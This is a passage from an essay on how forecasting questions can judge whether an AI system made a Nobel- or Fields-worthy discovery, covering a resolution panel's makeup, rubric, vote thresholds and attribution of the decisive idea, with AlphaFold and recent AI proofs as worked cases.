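A question writer who doesn't want to wait for an awarding body can use the quality reading, which keeps the prize's standard but doesn't require the award. The quickest way is to write "worthy of a Nobel Prize" and add nothing else. A Manifold market, *AI: Major scientific discovery by 2030*, took roughly this approach. Its one-sentence criterion required "Nobel Prize worth work in a legitimate field" and excluded "some obscure theorem" and technical tasks such as managing a fusion reactor.

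Traders wanted to know whether AlphaFold counted. One thought protein folding should count and that the market should perhaps have resolved already. Another asked whether the discovery had to be bigger than that, and someone else asked for clearer criteria. A trader suggested that the market should clearly resolve yes if AlphaFold won a Nobel.

AlphaFold's makers won a Nobel Prize, but that doesn't settle the market's question, because the Academy honoured people for building the system. A stored copy shows the market open at 86%, which is hard to interpret. Some traders may have expected a great discovery by 2030, while others may have thought AlphaFold already was one and were waiting for the market's creator to agree. Manifold's question about AlphaFold's creators avoided this ambiguity by naming the official Nobel website as its source. No website lists the discoveries that deserve a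 prize, so a question about quality needs people to judge them.

### The core clause

The panel needs a precise question to answer. This one keeps the prize's standard and removes the rules that exclude an AI:

> Had living people made this finding by the same steps, would it have merited the prize?

Mathematicians already compare AI results to prize-winning work. In October 2026 OpenAI published several hundred results from an unreleased model, including a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Earlier mathematicians had shown that the zeta function has no zeros in a region that narrows with height, and the new result gives a zero-free strip of fixed width. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal", Alex Kontorovich wrote, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Kontorovich made this comparison without considering the medal's under-40 rule, and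 a panel should also set that rule aside.

The words "by the same steps" mean that the panel has to judge the work in front of it as if a person had submitted it, rather than imagine the better work a person might have produced. A person who had spent ten years solving the Navier–Stokes problem would probably have written readable papers and developed new methods along the way, but OpenAI's system produced a dense 166-page manuscript. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct, but James Maynard has found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

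The same words matter for the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim that a certain type of function also works in reverse. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample. The problem was famous, and the mathematician Stephen Smale had put it on a list of 18 for the twenty-first century. But the mathematician Andrew Blumberg said that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing", according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. There are a great many polynomials, and machines can check them more easily than people can. Blumberg still called the result a significant achievement for AI. A panel that confused a result's value to mathematics with its significance for AI could judge it worthy of a prize because it was surprising that a machine had found it.

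### Setting up the panel

Forecasters call a group that decides such cases a resolution panel or a resolution council. Metaculus uses councils for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1% on its site. The resolution criterion names the council, which may be a group or one person, and Metaculus can replace any member who becomes unavailable.

A bet between Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, and the mathematician Daniel Litt shows how the single-judge version works. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, bet that by March 2030 AI would be able to write number theory papers as good as those in *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. Litt is both a party to the bet and its judge. He has promised to lean towards Besiroglu if the case is unclear, and by February 2026 he expected to lose, according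 to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). The arrangement seems to be working, but mainly because Litt is honest. The two men also had to clarify the terms after the market opened, including whether the AI had to produce one great paper or more than one.

A question with thousands of forecasters needs a more reliable panel. The organiser first chooses the members. Nine is a practical number, for example three past laureates, three former members of the prize's committee and three scientists qualified to nominate. Laureates know what winning work looks like in their own field, but many won for work done decades ago. Former committee members have compared candidates across fields, which is closer to the panel's task. There are more nominators to choose from, and they are often younger, so they are more likely to follow the latest research.

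The organiser then excludes people with an interest in the result. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper are laureates, but they work for an AI developer and should not judge its systems or its rivals'. Advisory roles count too. OpenAI named Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, to a new "independent mathematics advisory group" on 21 September 2026, NPR reported. He had also signed the medallists' letter criticising AI companies, so people could suspect him of bias in either direction, but only the advisory role should disqualify him. If the organiser also excluded everyone who had expressed an opinion about AI and mathematics, few medallists would be left. Panel members also shouldn't bet on the question.

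The third step is to fix a rubric before anyone knows which findings the panel will judge. Bengt Nordén's three marks of a Nobel discovery, which Scientific American reported, can serve as a sample:

| Nordén's mark | Question for the panel | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | Has anyone outside the original group used the finding for something they needed? | Treatments, tools, materials or, in mathematics, other proofs |
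| Rich in impact | Has it changed work in more than one laboratory or field? | Follow-up papers, new projects, abandoned methods |
| Leads to further understanding | Can people now explain or investigate something that they couldn't before? | New theories, predictions or questions |

The three marks alone are too low a standard, because thousands of good papers meet them to some degree. The panel also needs something to compare the finding with, such as the prize's five most recent awards on the day the question opened. Fixing the list keeps the threshold from rising as AI produces more discoveries.

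Next the organiser gives every member the same evidence, which should include the publication, independent attempts to check the result, later work that builds on it, and the AI system's records. Those records can be so large that someone independent would have to search and summarise them. OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes alone, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The panel also needs to know what the system had learned from. No evidence shows that OpenAI trained its model on Buckmaster and Alpöge's private drafts, as Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026) points out, but a panel can't tell from the published proof whether it did.

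The timing of the vote matters as much as the contents of the file. An early vote could reward the kind of short-lived success Yaghi warned about. The Riemann proof has the opposite problem. The checks leave little doubt that it is correct, but nobody can yet tell how much mathematicians will learn from it. Terence Tao has said that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is too long and rough to tell whether it does either. Waiting two years before the vote would help with both problems and still be far shorter than the usual wait for a Nobel.

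Members then vote privately before discussing the case, so that a famous laureate can't sway the others. The organiser publishes the count and each member's reasons, though not necessarily who wrote which. Forecasters need to know within weeks why they won or lost, whereas Nobel committees keep this information secret for 50 years.

Metaculus normally rejects a question if resolving it would take its staff more than about 15 minutes, though it makes exceptions for important ones. A panel of nine experts who each spend two eight-hour days on a case would use about 600 times as much time, which only a few questions can justify.

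### Testing the panel on old findings

Nobody knows in advance whether nine eminent scientists can tell prize-winning work from work that is merely very good. The organiser can test this by asking them to judge older findings mixed in with the new one, for example six that won the prize and six from good papers in the same fields that nobody nominated for it.

The organiser should choose the non-winners carefully. Merton lists Oswald Avery among the great scientists who never won a Nobel, and a member who voted for his work on DNA would be showing good judgement. If the test marked that vote as wrong, it would reward members for copying the committee's mistakes. Members will also recognise famous winners, so the organiser should use less well-known prizes and describe each finding using only the evidence available two years after its publication. Otherwise the panel would compare findings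 proven useful over decades with findings that have only two years of evidence.

If the AI's finding is obscure enough, its description can leave out that an AI made it. Panel members would then answer the core clause without imagining anything. This wouldn't work for the Riemann proof, which every mathematician has heard of.

Nine members voting on twelve old findings cast 108 votes, enough to estimate roughly how often the members are right. If they are right about 70% of the time and vote independently, that estimate should usually be within about nine percentage points of the true rate. An estimate for any individual member would be much less precise, because it would be based on only twelve votes.

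### How many votes to require

Suppose that each of nine members is right 70% of the time, whether the finding is worthy or not, and that they make their mistakes independently. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is

C(9, *k*) × 0.7<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.3<sup>9−*k*</sup>

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of nine. Adding up the chances for five or more gives 90%. The panel therefore accepts 90% of worthy findings by simple majority, and wrongly accepts 10% of unworthy ones. The last column of the table assumes that only one candidate in twenty is worthy.

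| Votes needed | Worthy findings accepted | Unworthy findings accepted | Share of accepted findings that are worthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| 6 of 9 | 73% | 2.5% | 60% |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 0.4% | 85% |

A simple majority works less well when worthy findings are rare. Among 1,000 candidates with 50 worthy ones, it would accept 45 of the 50 but also about 94 of the other 950. Requiring six votes would reduce the wrongly accepted findings to 24 and still keep 36 of the worthy ones. If nominators screened the candidates so well that half were worthy, 90% of the findings accepted by simple majority would be worthy, and requiring six votes would help less.

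The risk also grows with the number of candidates, because a question about "any finding" resolves yes if the panel accepts even one. If the panel considers three unworthy findings, a simple majority accepts at least one 27% of the time. Requiring six votes lowers this to 7%. A criterion should therefore limit how many findings the panel considers, or a company could keep submitting new ones until the panel accepted one.

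These numbers are right only if the members make their mistakes independently, which they probably won't. They read the same newspapers, trained in the same traditions and may share a fear or enthusiasm about AI. In the extreme case where all nine always vote alike, the panel accepts 30% of unworthy findings, just as a single member would, however many votes the rule requires.

A milder bias also does a lot of damage. Suppose one unworthy finding in five comes with publicity that misleads the whole panel, so that each member is right only 20% of the time. On the other four, each member is right 82.5% of the time, so the average is still 70%. The six-vote rule would then accept 18% of unworthy findings instead of 2.5%. Adding members wouldn't help, because the publicity would mislead most of them too. Choosing members from different fields and countries, and giving them the evidence before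 the press coverage starts, would help more.

The old findings can reveal such a bias. If members were independent and right 70% of the time, six or more of them would be wrong about the same finding in only 2.5% of cases, or 0.3 times on average in a test with twelve old findings. If this happened three times, the organiser should stop trusting the table and replace some of the members.

### The AI's own part

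The core clause doesn't cover how much of the work the AI did, so the panel needs a second vote on that. The panel could apply the Nobel Turing Challenge's rule that the AI must work "fully or highly autonomously". Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, takes this to include deciding which questions to answer, experiments to run and data to analyse, according to Scientific American.

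Besiroglu and Litt set a demanding standard, which also required the AI to work without detailed guidance on the mathematics. In 2025 Litt added that traders should expect a yes if an AI autonomously proved something like the Riemann hypothesis before 2030. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reports that the proof arrived in November 2026, but that Alpöge had steered the research before Claude made dozens of suggestions that left him in awe, including the length of a crucial chain of mathematical steps. Even this proof would fall short on a strict reading of "autonomously".

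A less demanding clause asks who supplied the decisive idea. The table separates it from the other parts of a discovery.

| Part of the work | AlphaFold's predicted structures | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People | People | Alpöge |
| Supplying the decisive idea | People, who designed the system for this problem | AI agents, with people passing ideas between them | Alpöge at first, then mostly Claude |
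| Checking the answer | Experimenters | A computer | Computers |
| Seeing why it mattered | People | People | People |

Stefan Hell's objection, that recognising a finding's importance is part of making the discovery, applies to the last row. He told Grove that someone will have to understand when an AI is right, confirm the result in the laboratory and make sure the world knows. People did this in every column of the table.

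Ross King, who is far more optimistic about AI scientists, has said something similar about large language models: "It doesn't even know what it's doing is science." This suggests that Hell's point does more than protect human credit, though it is weaker for a famous problem such as the Riemann hypothesis.

A criterion can meet Hell's objection by requiring the AI to recognise its own discovery. A good test is whether the system singled out this finding from its others and correctly explained why it mattered before any person did. Calling the result important isn't enough, since the system might say that about every result. OpenAI's October release would have been a good occasion to try this. The company had set its model about 4,000 problems, according to thezvi, so someone could have asked the model to pick its ten most important results and compared its picks with mathematicians' choices.

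Alternatively, the question writer could concede the point and ask whether an AI supplied the decisive idea for a prize-worthy finding, without saying that the AI discovered it. That seems a reasonable concession for most forecasts. Anyone who wants to know whether AI can recognise great science can ask that separately, so that one unmet condition doesn't hide everything else the system did.

Yaghi doesn't expect AI to surpass people in creativity or judgement any time soon. He thinks that people can "operate in chaos much more flexibly than a computer", and that asking the right questions will become harder than answering them. Work in his own laboratory shows why the parts of a discovery need to be separated. His group described its crystal chemistry to ChatGPT in a page and a half. Most of the suggestions were obvious, but a few were things the chemists would never have thought of. In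 two weeks and three rounds of experiments, they made a more crystalline material than anyone had reported. Yaghi's group chose the problem and selected from the suggestions, but ChatGPT may well have supplied the decisive idea. Under a clause about ideas, this could count as the AI's work, but under Gil's standard it would not.

Walter Gilbert, who shared the 1980 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, worries that AI models learn from scientific papers containing errors and invented results, and that people accept what the models produce as truth. The evidence rules can address this by requiring an independent check. Gilbert also thinks big discoveries come from experiments that turn up something "beyond your hypothesis", and he worries that researchers who rely on AI may all end up asking the same narrow questions. The panel can't fix that. A criterion could require the finding to be unexpected, but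 that would exclude a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which most mathematicians have assumed for decades to be true. It makes more sense to accept that an expected finding can deserve a prize, and to treat a yes from the panel as weaker evidence that AI can make the kind of discovery Gilbert values.

The second vote also makes it more likely that a deserving finding will be rejected. On the same assumptions as before, a finding that deserves to pass both votes will do so only 53% of the time if each vote requires six members. Requiring only a simple majority in the second vote raises this to 66%. The lower bar is easier to defend in the second vote because members can consult records of who did what and don't have to judge how important the finding will be.

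### A complete model criterion

The author of a question fills in the name of the prize, such as the Nobel Prize in Chemistry or the Fields Medal.

> This question resolves yes if a finding first made public between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030 passes both votes below in January 2033. A set of closely related results can count as one finding. Nine people vote: three past winners of the prize, three former members of its committee and three senior researchers who could nominate for it. The question names them, and six reserves, on the day it opens. Nobody may vote who has bet on this question, written a paper with anyone involved in the finding or, in the past five years, worked for, advised or owned shares in an AI developer. If fewer than nine eligible people remain, the question is void. The panel considers the three findings that its members propose most often, each of which an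 independent group must have checked. Every member receives the same file, with the publication, the checks, later work that uses the finding, and the AI system's records, including what people told it. In the first vote, members answer "Had living people made this finding by the same steps, would it have merited the prize?" They ignore all rules about who can win and how many can share. They judge how useful the finding is, how much impact it has had and whether it leads to further understanding, and compare it with the prize's five most recent awards on the day this question opened. The finding needs six votes to pass. In the second vote, members answer "Did an AI system supply the decisive idea, with no equally important contribution from a person?" Choosing the problem, checking the answer, building a general-purpose system and publishing earlier work do not count as contributions. Designing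 a system for this particular problem and producing unpublished work that the AI learned from do count. The finding needs five votes to pass, and it fails if the developer withholds the records. Members cast both votes in private before any discussion, and the organiser publishes the counts and reasons within a month.

The model text counts a claim as failed if missing records leave it unproved. This is harsh on a forecaster who correctly predicted a great AI discovery. Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when the facts remain too uncertain, and annuls it when the facts are clear but its wording doesn't cover them. Either outcome would be fairer to the forecaster, but it would let a developer cancel an awkward question by keeping its records secret. The model text voids a question only when there is no proper panel to judge it.

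A question writer who agrees with Hell can add one sentence to the second vote: "The system must also have singled out this finding from its other results and correctly explained its importance before any person did."

### AlphaFold and the Navier–Stokes proof

Dates aside, AlphaFold would probably pass the first vote and fail the second. The finding is the collection of 200 million predicted protein structures, since people designed the method. If a team of people had worked out that many structures by the same steps, biologists everywhere would have used them. A panel member could object that the predictions don't explain how a protein folds, but the finding is strong on usefulness and impact.

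In the second vote, the AI did produce the structures, but Jumper, Hassabis and their colleagues designed AlphaFold 2 for this problem. That design was at least as important as running it on millions of proteins, so the question would resolve no. Traders in the Manifold market had no way to say that the work deserved a prize but that the decisive idea wasn't the AI's.

The Navier–Stokes proof would be considered for the Fields Medal, and the panel's decision could depend on when it voted. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands, though he thought it could help advance the field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster said that deeper insight into the equations could provide new tools for understanding fluids, but that mathematicians so far have the answer without much of that insight. Hairer added that everyone had expected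 this to be the next Millennium problem solved, which makes the result a little less remarkable. A panel that voted in late 2026 might well have rejected the proof under the third of Nordén's marks.

By early 2029 the panel would know much more about the proof's influence. If other mathematicians had managed to extract its ideas, the panel would probably accept it, because mathematicians already considered the problem one of the most important in the field. If they had instead built on the stronger result that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced in November 2026, OpenAI's proof would have been first but had little influence of its own, and some members would vote against it.

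The second vote leans towards yes. OpenAI started work on 1 September 2026 after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a related problem, according to International Business Times, but choosing the problem doesn't count. Neither does the published strategy of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng, which the proof resembles. The difficulty is that OpenAI's researchers passed key ideas between teams of agents, as Metz (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems*. They were only messengers if they passed on everything, but if they picked out the few promising ideas from many useless ones, they supplied some of the judgement that Yaghi and Hell consider essential, and members could reasonably call that an equal contribution.

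The panel would need OpenAI's records to decide this and to check whether the model had learned from anyone's unpublished work. If OpenAI refused to hand them over, the proof would fail the second vote. With the extra sentence for Hell, the proof would almost certainly fail even with full records, because people had recognised the problem's importance long before the agents started work.
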